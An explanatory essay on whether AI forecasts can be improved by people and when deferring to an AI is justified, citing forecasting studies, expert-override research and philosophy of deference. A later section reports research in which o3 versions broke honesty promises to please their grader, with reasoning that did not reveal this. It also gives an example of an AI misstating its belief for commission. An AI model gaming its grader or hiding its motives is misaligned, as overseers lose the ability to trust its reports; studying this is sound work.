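Some studies look for errors in a consistent direction. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (May 2026), Wu, Lu and colleagues tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. Among other things, the models had to predict whether and when each advance would happen. All six predicted dates that were too late. For advances after the models' training data ended, the median error was 6.5 months for GPT-5.4, 13 months for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 26 months for the much older GPT-4o.

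Moving the dates in these forecasts earlier would not necessarily improve them, because the test included only advances that had already happened by March 2026. That selection would make even an ideal forecaster look too slow. For example, if scientists will solve ten equally hard problems, one a year from 2025 to 2034, in an order nobody can foresee, the best guess for each is the middle of that period, around 2029 or 2030. Researchers who collect the solved problems at the end of 2026 will find only two and conclude that the forecasts were about four years too late.

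This is the same mistake as sorting an estimator's past answers by outcome. To show a real bias, the researchers would have to choose the questions before the outcomes were known and count the advances that failed to arrive. They give only one example of a question chosen this way. In April 2026, when the best score on a test of how well AI operates a computer was 79.6%, they asked when it would reach 83%. It did so the next month, earlier than all the models had predicted.

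Wu and colleagues found that a rule that always gives the average date of the advances did much better than the models. Nobody could have used this rule beforehand, because it requires knowing when the advances happened.

The yes-or-no questions give better evidence of foreseeable error. The models had to tell real advances from altered versions that had not happened. None got more than 53% right, and all were overconfident. Extremizing would make these forecasts worse, though it helped the AIA Forecaster. So anyone correcting an AI's forecasts with a formula needs to know what kind of question the AI is answering.

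Wu and colleagues also gave people and GPT-4o the same evidence about 100 advances in AI. The people got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right, and GPT-4o got 52.5%. Participants were told to skip any events they recognized, but the events had already happened, so some people may have remembered more than they realized. The result is also weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

### Errors inherited from people

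AI systems learn much of what they know from human writing, so they could also learn human biases. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for such biases in the answers that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave to 568 old Metaculus questions. On average, the models' probabilities for "Yes" were 7 to 14 percentage points too high, so anyone who knew this could have corrected for it by lowering them. The Metaculus community scored 0.084, far better than the best model's 0.161 (lower is better). But the models had to answer with a single number, without searching or explaining their reasoning, which is a much weaker set-up than today's forecasting bots use.

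The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the models act almost like a single forecaster. Some of this correlation does not come from bias, because all three forecasts are compared with the same outcomes. For example, two people who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will make identical errors on every toss, though neither is biased.

Spiro also compared the models' average errors on five topics with the community's errors before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The two sets of errors were similar, with a correlation of 0.87. For example, both the models and the community overestimated the chance of technological events by about 25 percentage points. Spiro takes this as a sign that the models inherited human biases.

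That explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The correlation covers only five topics and just missed the usual threshold for significance, and the technology figure for people is based on 16 questions. A few surprising outcomes could have made both the people and the models look biased in the same way. The similarity disappeared after November 2022, but the samples were again too small to show a real change.

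If AI systems inherit human biases, the resulting errors will be especially hard for people to foresee. Someone who also expects new technology to arrive too soon will find nothing wrong with an AI's overoptimistic date. The AI could then be efficient relative to that person and still be biased. Revealing the error would take either a record of past forecasts or someone without the bias.

### The ceiling on forecasting skill

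AI forecasts may soon stop improving because the best human forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discusses an argument for this by Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets. The study found that the markets' typical errors were only about 3% smaller than those of simple statistical models for sports and 6% smaller for film revenues, so the remaining error may be mostly chance.

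Alexander is about 70% confident that AI will become much better than the best human forecasters. He points out that sports leagues try hard to make games unpredictable, for example by using salary caps to keep teams evenly matched. Political questions seem to leave more room for skill. Professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a constant guess of 50% by about 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 for the markets in the sports study.

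Alexander also makes rough guesses about how much better the best possible AI could be. He assumes, for example, that its lead over the best people will be as large as the markets' lead over the simple models, or as large as chess engines' lead over human champions. If a market of strong human forecasters gives a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen, he estimates that the best possible AI would give it between 54% and 62% on average. He admits that some of the numbers behind this are guesswork.

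If Reeves is right, an AI could become efficient with only a slight lead over people. But a tie in score doesn't show that either side has reached the limit of accuracy. If the AI and its rival have the same Brier score, S − R is zero, the best weight is one-half, and averaging the two forecasts improves the score by D/4. With a typical disagreement of 20 percentage points, D is 0.04 and the improvement is 0.01, about three times the gap between the AIA Forecaster and the superforecasters. At that level of disagreement, an AI with a score of 0.10 would gain nothing from mixing in a rival's forecasts only if the rival scored 0.14 or worse.

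Metaculus's logarithmic scores also reward averaging. In summer 2026, the team of the ten best bots trailed the Pros by only 0.26 points, so averaging the two teams' probabilities on yes-or-no questions would probably have beaten both, unless the teams agreed almost perfectly. Adding more bots would not have had the same effect, since a team of all 274 trailed the Pros by 12.08 points.

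## Studies of experts who check and override AI judgements

A formula can combine the Pros' forecasts with the bots', but a doctor who sees an AI's diagnosis usually has to judge whether to accept or overrule it. Overruling it helps only if the doctor knows something about the AI's errors and can tell when to act on that knowledge. Studies suggest that professionals often have such knowledge, but that the AI would often have done better alone.

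### A test for what experts know

An expert can be less accurate than an algorithm and still know something it doesn't, so comparing their accuracy can't show whether the expert has extra knowledge. The human who saw only h, for example, estimated T poorly but knew the AI's error exactly. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) designed a test that works whichever side is more accurate. It checks whether the expert's judgement still helps to predict the outcome once all the algorithm's inputs are known.

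Suppose two patients are identical in everything the algorithm takes into account. A doctor admits one to hospital and sends the other home, and only one of them turns out to have needed hospital care. If the doctor had nothing to go on beyond the algorithm's inputs, she was as likely to admit the wrong patient as the right one. The test applies this idea to many pairs at once:

1. Find pairs of cases with identical inputs, or inputs as similar as possible.
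2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two judgements, so that each case gets the judgement the expert made about the other.
3. Count the errors in the shuffled data, then repeat the shuffling many times.
4. Compare these counts with the expert's real number of errors. If hardly any shuffled version has so few, the expert was using information beyond the inputs.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with bleeding in the digestive tract who came to three American emergency departments between 2014 and 2018. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine patient characteristics, such as blood pressure and pulse. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient went on to need urgent treatment for the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as correct if the patient survived and stayed out of hospital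 for 30 days.

| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

A simple cut-off on the score would have been correct more often than the doctors, and the lower cut-offs would have missed very few patients who needed care. But the doctors used information that the score left out. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have changed the number of errors in only 44 pairs, increasing it in 42 and reducing it in two. If the doctors had used only the nine inputs, the chance of a split this favourable to them would have been about one in 18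 billion.

This is overwhelming evidence that the doctors had extra information, but it improved their accuracy by only about two percentage points. Each harmful swap turns two correct decisions into two wrong ones, so shuffling would have added 40 errors on average among these 2,000 patients. The doctors may have known more than this figure suggests, because they admitted nearly everyone and so rarely had to choose between two similar patients.

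Doctors can ask, for example, whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and are not among the score's inputs. An AI that read the patient's notes or listened to the conversation could use this fact too. The result therefore applies to any algorithm limited to these nine inputs, however sophisticated, but not to AI in general. It is a case of private information, which Yudkowsky's argument doesn't cover.

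The doctors' decisions could also have affected the outcomes. An admitted patient may get a procedure that they would not have had if sent home, which would make the admission look correct. Alur and colleagues think the data largely avoid this problem, because a different specialist usually decides on the treatment and the records show which discharged patients came back.

Because no two patients will look identical to an AI that reads entire medical files, researchers can instead pair cases for which the AI gave the same prediction. The test then comes close to measuring whether the AI is epistemically efficient relative to the expert. If swapping the expert's judgements within pairs makes them less accurate, the expert knows something the AI has failed to use.

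Even if shuffling makes no clear difference, the AI may not be efficient. The 100 pairs from the emergency departments produced only five harmful swaps and one helpful one, too few to rule out chance. The test would also miss an error that is the same in every case, like the bathroom scale's extra kilogram. An expert who subtracted a kilogram from every reading would give the same answer for both members of a pair, so swapping the answers would change nothing.

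### Advisers whose advice changes the outcome

The test is harder to interpret when experts are trying to change the outcome. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) used it to study advisers at Georgia State University who took part in a randomized trial of a programme combining intensive advising with software that flagged at-risk students. The programme raised the six-year graduation rate by 7%, and Schechtman and colleagues wanted to know how much the advisers' own knowledge had contributed.

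In an example based on a real case, a student tells an adviser about a medical condition that makes it hard to walk far, and the adviser plans a timetable with classrooms close together. An algorithm that used only the university's records would lack the information to do this.

The advisers recorded which of 20 kinds of help they gave at each meeting. Five of these predicted the student's grades or return the next term in a way that the student's background data did not explain. These five made up two-thirds of all the help given.

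Three of the five predicted worse grades. For example, students whose advisers told them to correct their schedules were less likely to get a high average that term. It seems more likely that advisers gave this advice to students who were already in trouble than that the advice did harm.

Schechtman and colleagues prove that data of this kind can't show whether advisers chose the right students to help. The same statistics can arise whether advisers picked the students who would benefit most or the help worked equally well for everyone. Students who plan to return may also be the ones who ask for a schedule. The researchers therefore read the advisers' notes, which often mentioned money problems, career goals and personal circumstances. This makes it more plausible that the advisers were using such information.

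The comparison was also rather easy for the advisers, because the background data covered only what the university knew when a student enrolled, such as school grades and test scores. An adviser might have passed the test just by looking up last term's grades, which software can also do.

### When experts supply the right answers

Some experts have no information that the algorithm lacks, but interpret it differently. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, studied eight algorithms that looked for a partly or fully collapsed lung in 500 chest X-rays. The algorithms came from a public competition and appeared in a 2021 paper, so they are old. Since no two X-rays are identical, Alur and colleagues grouped those that none of the algorithms could tell apart.

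Overall, three radiologists did about as well as the algorithms. But all eight algorithms reported a collapsed lung in the same 148 X-rays, so their answers couldn't separate the real cases in this group from the false alarms. The radiologists' answers helped to do this. One radiologist reported a collapse in 84% of the real cases and 57% of the false alarms.

The radiologists had only the X-rays, so they must have noticed something in the images that the algorithms missed. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently capable AI to correct this kind of error. In a second task, people had information that the algorithm lacked. They looked at photos of teams who had tried to escape from a puzzle room and guessed which teams had succeeded, while the algorithm used only 33 features of each photo. The algorithm was right 72% of the time, and the best group of people 67%. The people's guesses still helped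 to separate successes from failures among photos that the algorithm scored alike.

A weakness of the X-ray study is that the "true" diagnosis was the majority vote of five other radiologists. The three radiologists may have matched this vote partly because radiologists share training and habits. If radiologists all tend to overlook some sign of a collapsed lung, an algorithm would get a worse score for noticing it.

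The problem is worse when no later outcome can show who was right. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a project of the AI company Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested whether models can choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Ten safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, first alone and then after discussing them in pairs. Before the discussions, they agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time.

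Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others were at about chance. The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance.

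Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. At least on this test, models with strong general capability did not reliably agree with experts.

The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because a person saw a clear difference in each of the 92 pairs, and the people had discussed the proposals while the models had not. Even so, Baig and colleagues found an error that people could foresee. The models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its question, such as how to test defences against an attack, although the instructions had told both researchers and models not to focus on this.

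The error seems to have been large when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right, by the researchers' standard, on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18. Someone who knew this could have done better than Fable 5 by reversing its choices on those 18 pairs, though that is a small sample. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

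None of this shows which proposals were better, because nobody carried out the research and compared the results. Suppose experts pick the better proposal in 70 pairs out of 100. A model that always picked the better one would agree with them 70 times. A model that copied their preferences would agree 100 times and be wrong 30 times. A low score can therefore mean that a model has poor judgement or that it has noticed something the experts missed. These models score so close to chance that poor judgement is the more likely explanation, but the score will become less informative as models improve.

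Agreement among the experts is also only weak evidence that they are right. If they were all equally accurate and made independent mistakes, 77% agreement would mean that each was right about 87% of the time. If they shared a mistaken view of what makes research useful, they could agree just as often but be right much less often. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) avoided expert opinion by ranking papers by how quickly they gathered citations. Citation speed is a real outcome, but it partly measures what is fashionable.

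### What happens when people have the final say

Even experts who know something about an AI's errors may not improve its answers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In over 95% of the combinations, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer.

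On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding the AI improved people's results by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better alone, but adding people worsened the AI's results by 0.54 when the AI was better alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that shows both patterns. People did three tasks with the same kind of AI assistance. In each of the two tasks below, the AI was right 73% of the time.

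| Task | People alone | AI alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI on it. People who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones, for example, are unlikely to be able to tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. If this is right, letting people overrule an AI will do more harm the further it surpasses them.

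The average loss of 0.23 may be slightly exaggerated, because choosing "whichever was better" as the baseline is subject to the optimizer's curse. When people and AI are about equally good, the one with the higher measured score was probably somewhat lucky. This can't explain much of the loss in cases like the hotel reviews, where the AI was far ahead.

The pattern has continued with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked only at generative AI, such as chatbots, and included 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The 0.35 figure rests on 171 comparisons, and its margin of error overlaps with that of the 2024 figure, so it doesn't show that the problem has grown. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers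 checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis excludes work that has not passed peer review, which probably leaves out most studies of the latest models.

In the 2026 data, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. But Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the studies with divided work may differ from the rest in other ways. Kaufman divides the work similarly in chess, improving Leela's play by preparing its openings and leaving the moves to the engine.

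### From knowing about an error to correcting it

The X-ray study shows how real information can fail to improve an answer. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients in the group had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. A hospital that accepted the algorithms' answer for every patient would make 42 errors. If it let the first radiologist overrule the algorithms, it would correctly clear 18 patients and wrongly clear 17, leaving 41 errors. Letting the third radiologist overrule them would also leave 41. The second would correctly clear 20 but wrongly clear 29, raising the number of errors to 51.

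All three radiologists had some knowledge that the algorithms lacked, yet overruling the algorithms would have gained almost nothing or made things worse. Missing a collapsed lung may also be worse than a false alarm, in which case even the first radiologist's overrides would do more harm than good.

The hospital could use the radiologist's opinion to adjust a probability, rather than treat every disagreement as proof that the algorithms are wrong. In this group, the chance of a collapsed lung is 72% before anyone asks the first radiologist. It rises to 79% if the radiologist reports a collapse and falls to 49% if not. These adjusted probabilities have a Brier score of 0.187, compared with 0.203 for giving every patient 72%. The improvement might be a little smaller on new patients, since the adjustment comes from this group's data.

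People find this kind of adjustment hard to make in their heads. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment with radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues as suggesting that people struggle to revise their beliefs appropriately when they see an AI's prediction.

Experts who check an AI's judgement can go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. If a radiologist and an AI have both raised their estimates because of the same shadow on an X-ray, the AI's answer should not make her more confident. But if she ignores the AI to avoid this mistake, she will also miss anything it detected that she did not.

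Byun and Wilder show that even a perfectly rational person can have trouble benefiting from an AI of uncertain quality. In their model, a person has her own forecast and an AI's. She knows how closely the two tend to agree, but not exactly how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. She wants to move her forecast towards the AI's by some fixed rule that is sure to reduce her average squared error, whichever of the possibilities is true. If both forecasts are noisy measurements with normally distributed errors, such a rule exists only when

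c < d(1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between her forecast and the truth, d is the lowest covariance she considers possible between the AI's forecast and the truth, and c is the highest covariance she considers possible between her errors and the AI's. Covariance measures how strongly two things rise and fall together.

Suppose d is 0.4. If r² is 0.5, the condition holds as long as c is below 0.2. If she is a better forecaster, with an r² of 0.9, c must be below 0.04. So the better she is, the less her errors can overlap with the AI's before she loses the guarantee. When the errors overlap a lot, the AI's forecast may mostly contain the same mistake as hers, and she can't be sure that moving towards it will help. If she knew exactly how accurate the AI was, she could benefit from any new information it had.

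Byun and Wilder then compared people's errors with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, both from 2025. The correlation was 0.96 on forecasting questions from ForecastBench and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. They tried to make the errors less alike by changing the instructions, for example by telling the model to argue against the obvious answer. Only one of the combinations they tried produced a negative correlation, on the social science experiments, and combining the forecasts in that case reduced the squared error by about 6%.

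The correlation of 0.96 may be misleading. People's mean squared error on those questions was 0.514, about twice what always answering 50% would give on yes-or-no questions, but it fell to 0.154 after a simple recalibration. Something about the questions or the scoring may have pushed people's and models' errors in the same direction. Some of the correlation also comes from comparing both sets of forecasts with the same outcomes, as with Spiro's three models.

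People can reduce their uncertainty about an AI by keeping a record of its answers and the outcomes. With enough past X-rays and reliable diagnoses, a hospital can learn that a certain radiologist's disagreement should lower the chance of a collapsed lung from 72% to 49%. People choosing between safety proposals have no comparable record of which projects succeeded, so a researcher may be right that a model overrates proposals that answer the question neatly and still not know how many points to take off.

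## What the claim would justify about deferring to an AI

If that model were epistemically efficient relative to the researcher, there would be no points to take off. The formula for efficiency was E[T − x | x, K] = 0, where T is the truth, x is the AI's estimate and K is everything the observer knows. Since the observer knows x, it can come out of the average, which leaves

E[T | x, K] = x

If an AI is efficient relative to you, then once you have heard its estimate, your best estimate of the truth is the same number. The converse also holds, so an AI is efficient relative to you exactly when you should defer to it, meaning that you adopt its estimate in place of your own judgement.

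Suppose your own calculations put the hydrogen in a star at 130 units, and an AI estimates 100. If the AI is efficient relative to you, your estimate should now be 100 too. Your calculations are part of K, and the formula already allows for them, so moving even slightly from 100 towards 130 would increase your expected squared error.

This rule is useful only if you have reason to think the AI is efficient. You might in fact be unable to predict its errors, but without evidence of that, you have no reason to defer.

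### Experts and gurus

Philosophers had proposed nearly the same rule for human advisers. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, adapts a term from Haim Gaifman and says that you treat an adviser as an expert on some subject if, for every claim H about it,

P(H | the adviser's probability for H is x) = x

Here P is your own probability, which already reflects everything you know, so K doesn't need to appear. Elga treats his local weather forecaster this way, so if she gives rain a 60% chance, he does too.

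Elga points out that this involves deferring to two different things, the forecaster's information and her judgement of what it implies. A drunk forecaster may have excellent information and judge it badly. A sober one may judge well but not know that Elga has been secretly seeding the clouds to make it rain. If she gives rain a 5% chance, he shouldn't copy her, but he shouldn't ignore her either. He should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser whom you treat in this way a guru:

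P(H | the adviser's probabilities are P′) = P′(H | X)

X is the information that you have and the adviser lacks.

Yudkowsky's argument concerns a superintelligence's judgement, not facts that only you know. So even if it succeeds, it only justifies treating a superintelligence as a guru. You would have to tell it what you know before you could treat it as an expert, and even then it might doubt your word when you know you are telling the truth.

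Elga thinks experts and gurus are rare, because hardly anyone deserves complete deference whatever they say. If his forecaster predicted a rain of eggplants, he would conclude she had gone mad. Yudkowsky and Soares say you should doubt your own analysis when a far superior mind seems to be wrong, but a strange enough answer is also evidence that the AI is faulty. Suppose you are 99% sure that an AI works properly, and that a working AI would predict a rain of eggplants once in a billion forecasts and a faulty one once in a million. If the AI predicts one, the chance that it is faulty rises from 1% to about 91%.

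### Handing over a decision without copying the estimate

The expert rule fails when an adviser is unsure of its own expertise. Suppose an AI is only 70% sure that it is the best available forecaster. If you suppose that it is the best and therefore adopt all its opinions, you will have to be only 70% sure of what you are supposing. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues call such an adviser modest in *Deference Done Better* (2021) and look for a rule that allows modesty.

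One existing repair is to adopt the opinions the adviser would have after learning that it is the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule is too weak. In their example there are two possibilities, and the adviser always gives the true one a 20% chance. Learning the expert's opinions therefore tells you which possibility is true. It would tell the adviser too, so the two of you would agree and the rule would be satisfied. But anyone who let this adviser choose between even bets on the two possibilities would lose every time.

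They propose instead that you defer to an adviser when, for any decision, you would rather use the adviser's probabilities than your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition called Total Trust:

E[T | x ≥ t] ≥ t

If all you learn is that the adviser's estimate of a quantity is at least 50, your own estimate should be at least 50 as well. The same must hold for every quantity and every threshold. This condition is provably equivalent to expecting the adviser's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours by any reasonable measure.

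If you trust the adviser only on one subject, this condition is weaker than the expert rule. *Local Trust*, a post based on the same work, gives the example of a forecaster called Alice:

| Alice's forecast of rain | How often she gives it | Your estimate after hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 day in 15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1 day in 3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2 days in 5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1 day in 5 | 0% |

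Alice is not efficient relative to you, because you can tell that her 75% is five points too high. You would still do better to let her decide than to decide without her forecast. Suppose a ticket costs 72 cents and pays $1 if it rains. Without her forecast, you give rain a 40% chance, so you would refuse the ticket and gain nothing. Alice would buy it whenever she says 75% or 100%, for an average gain of 1.2 cents a day. If you heard her forecast and then decided for yourself, you would buy only when she says 100%, for an average gain of 1.9 cents a day.

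You can therefore be justified in letting an AI make your decisions well before it becomes efficient relative to you. This supports Christiano's view that little depends on the threshold of efficiency. Once the AI reaches that threshold, you can no longer gain anything by hearing its answer and then adjusting it. Before then you can, but the studies of overriding suggest that people often fail to.

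### Whether an AI's word should replace your own reasons

Philosophers of expertise disagree about how you should treat your own reasons once you know an authority's judgement. Linda Zagzebski and others hold that the authority's judgement should replace them. Their critics, including Jennifer Lackey and Christoph Jäger, defend the total evidence view, which holds that you should weigh the two together. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies both views to AI and defends a version of the total evidence view.

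If the AI is efficient relative to you, both views lead to the same estimate. Once you know the AI's answer, weighing your own reasons won't change your estimate, however carefully you do it.

The total evidence view and the replacement view give different advice when the AI is more accurate than you but not efficient. The main argument for replacement is that mixing your own opinion with that of an authority with a better record risks making you less accurate. Whether it does depends on how much weight you give your opinion. In the earlier example of two distance measurements, giving the human's reading a weight of 10% lowered the AI's mean squared error from 1 to 0.9, but a weight of 50% would raise it to 2.5. Including the human's reading reduces the error if its weight is below 20% and increases it if the weight is higher. The total evidence view is therefore right about the best possible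 estimate, but replacement may be the safer habit for people who can't tell whether their opinion deserves a weight of 10% or 50%.

Lange argues that the usual objections to replacement are stronger for AI than for human experts. An AI's reasoning is hard to inspect, and an AI shows fewer signs of trouble, such as hesitation, than a human expert does. Its success may also lead users to assume that it has already considered whatever they have thought of. Lange considers this assumption dangerous. Yudkowsky thinks it would usually be correct about a superintelligence, but he doesn't claim this for the systems Lange has in mind.

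Under Lange's own rule, you defer to an AI of proven reliability unless one of four things is true:

- The question is outside the domain in which people have tested the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI has a systematic bias or keeps making the same kind of error.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees with it.
- You have independent reasons that it plausibly did not consider.

The first, second and fourth of these are familiar ways for efficiency to fail or remain unproven. The third also follows from the formula. If two AIs were both efficient relative to you after you had heard both answers, your best estimate would equal each answer, so the answers would be the same. Therefore, when two AIs disagree, at least one is not efficient relative to someone who has heard both.

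Lange also hopes that weighing their own reasons will help professionals keep their skills. If an AI were efficient, this practice wouldn't improve any of their answers. It could still be worth doing, because doctors who had lost their skills would find it hard to notice if the AI stopped being efficient.

Institutions may also need reasons they can show to others. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, distinguishes strong from weak deference and argues that only the weak kind suits courts and other settings where people can publicly justify relying on experts.

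### What efficiency would not justify

Efficiency concerns what an AI believes, and an AI may not say what it believes. Suppose an AI that sells houses on commission believes a house is worth $300,000 but tells buyers it is worth $330,000. Its belief may be impossible to improve on, but a buyer who knows about the commission can tell the stated figure is too high.

Training can unintentionally give a model a reason to slant its answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training, none of which had received safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about what is rewarded by its grader, the program that scores its answers. In one test, the model could complete a task only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise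 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. These tests measured conduct rather than numerical estimates, but a model that adapts its conduct to its grader might do the same with its answers.

An AI can also be efficient without sharing your goals. An AI might correctly predict that a new road would save each driver five minutes a day and destroy a park. You could accept both predictions and still prefer the park. Arbital's paperclip maximizer might have perfect knowledge of the world and a plan for making paperclips that nobody could improve on, and people would still have good reason to reject it. Dorst and colleagues describe deference as giving an adviser power of attorney, by which they mean that the adviser's probabilities guide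 the decision while the person's own values determine what counts as a good result.

Deference in one domain doesn't automatically extend to another. *Local Trust* suggests relying on the US National Weather Service for rain but ignoring it if it began to predict Nvidia's share price ten years ahead. The boundary is harder to see when one AI answers both kinds of question in the same confident style. An AI with an excellent record on elections, where the results arrive within months, might also tell you whether a different voting system would have prevented a civil war, even though nobody has ever scored its answers to questions like that.

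You can adopt an estimate and still allow for its uncertainty. If an AI predicts that a city will have 20 million inhabitants in 2150, but any number from 5 to 50 million would be unsurprising, the city shouldn't lay pipes as if the figure were certain. The formula covers only the average, so an AI could be efficient about the population and still exaggerate how sure anyone can be of it. You would have to ask it about the uncertainty separately, and check those answers too.

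Finally, calling a system superintelligent doesn't make it efficient. Suppose a company sells you a system as superintelligent, and you are 80% sure that it is efficient relative to you. It gives an estimate of 100. If it were not efficient, your best estimate after hearing its answer would be 150. Your overall estimate should be 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 150 = 110. As Elga points out, even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust, because you can't be certain of your ability to recognize one.

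### How to check an AI when the answers never arrive

Where outcomes do become known, people can learn about an AI from its record, as the forecasting contests do, but this takes many questions. If an AI's probabilities are around 50% and are five percentage points too high on average, it takes about 400 independent questions to distinguish that bias from chance at the usual standard of statistical significance. A bias of one point takes about 10,000. Even then, a clean record shows only that people haven't found a pattern with the methods they have tried.

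When we never learn the answer to a question, we need another way to check what an AI tells us. *Epistemic deference*, a page of notes, lists several ways to choose whom to defer to, including how well they do in fields where you are the expert. This test is reasonable for people, because their honesty and care often carry over from one subject to another. It is riskier for an AI that has learned from being scored, because an AI that aims at the truth and one that aims at whatever graders accept will give the same answers as long as the graders are right. Højmark and colleagues mention a program that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognize which hospital took them. Its good results on X-rays from familiar hospitals didn't show how well it would do at other hospitals.

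The method used by Højmark and colleagues suggests a way to check an AI's estimates for slant without knowing the right answers. Researchers could train one copy of the AI to believe that its graders favour high estimates and another to believe that they favour low ones. The number of hydrogen atoms in a star does not depend on what graders like, so if the two copies' estimates differ, at least one is slanted. If the estimates agree, that is weaker evidence that neither is slanted. Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through training partly because they found that models sometimes recognize tests of this sort when the prompt states what the grader wants.

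People can also check whether an AI's answers are consistent. Its probabilities of an event happening and not happening should add up to 100%, and its estimate for a whole country should equal the sum of its estimates for the regions. An AI that fails either check has made a mistake somewhere. But one that overestimates everything by 10% will pass the second check, because the total and its parts are too high by the same proportion.

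The martingale property, which He and colleagues used to test language models, gives a more powerful version of this check. Let x₁ be its estimate now and x₂ its estimate after it has seen new evidence. If it is efficient relative to you at both times, then

E[x₂ | x₁, K] = E[T | x₁, K] = x₁

If an AI is efficient relative to you, you should be unable to predict which way it will revise its estimate. Suppose an AI estimates how long a past war would have lasted if another country had joined it. Nobody will ever learn the answer, but if historians can repeatedly predict that the AI will raise such estimates after reading certain archives, it isn't efficient relative to them. This test exposes only errors that the AI later corrects. The program that settled on a 60% coin, for example, would pass because it never corrects its forecast.

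If you can follow an AI's explanation, you may not need to defer to the AI, because you can judge the reasons directly. For a long argument, *Epistemic deference* suggests checking a random part more thoroughly than the rest. If you check 30 randomly chosen steps and find no mistake, you can be fairly confident that fewer than 10% of the steps contain a mistake you would recognize. But a single bad step can invalidate a proof, and there may be mistakes you can't recognize.

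Explanations can also make people trust an AI more than they should. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that visible step-by-step reasoning encourages people to attribute human qualities to an AI and to think it knows better than they do. The paper counts a calculator as a legitimate authority because people understand its abilities and limits well enough. An AI's written reasoning may not give people this understanding of the AI. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30–32% of their transcripts but acted to please it in 39–42%, so in some cases the written reasoning didn't show why they acted as they did.

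These checks can identify some AIs that are not efficient, and an AI that keeps passing them deserves more trust than an untested one. But none of them can show that an AI is efficient on questions without known answers. For that, people have to rely on arguments about how the AI works and how developers trained it.

### The dispute about modesty

Because the checks are incomplete, people also have to decide how far to trust their own judgement about whom to trust. Some think you should almost never favour your own view over that of the experts or the majority, because people who wrongly believe they reason unusually well are as confident of it as those who are right. Yudkowsky calls this modest epistemology and rejects it, though he recommends great respect for a superintelligence.

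Yudkowsky objects that modesty makes you throw away evidence about yourself. In the version he attacks, you consider only that you are one of many people who think they reason well, and assume you are as fallible as the average member of that group. By the same rule, the first superintelligence should conclude that it is a psychiatric patient, since everyone who has so far believed themselves far more intelligent than any human has been wrong. It would have to ignore its detailed evidence that engineers had built it. He also argues that hardly anyone follows the rule consistently. For example, an atheist who defers to the majority of physicists, but not to the majority of humanity about God, has already used their own judgement to decide which majority counts.

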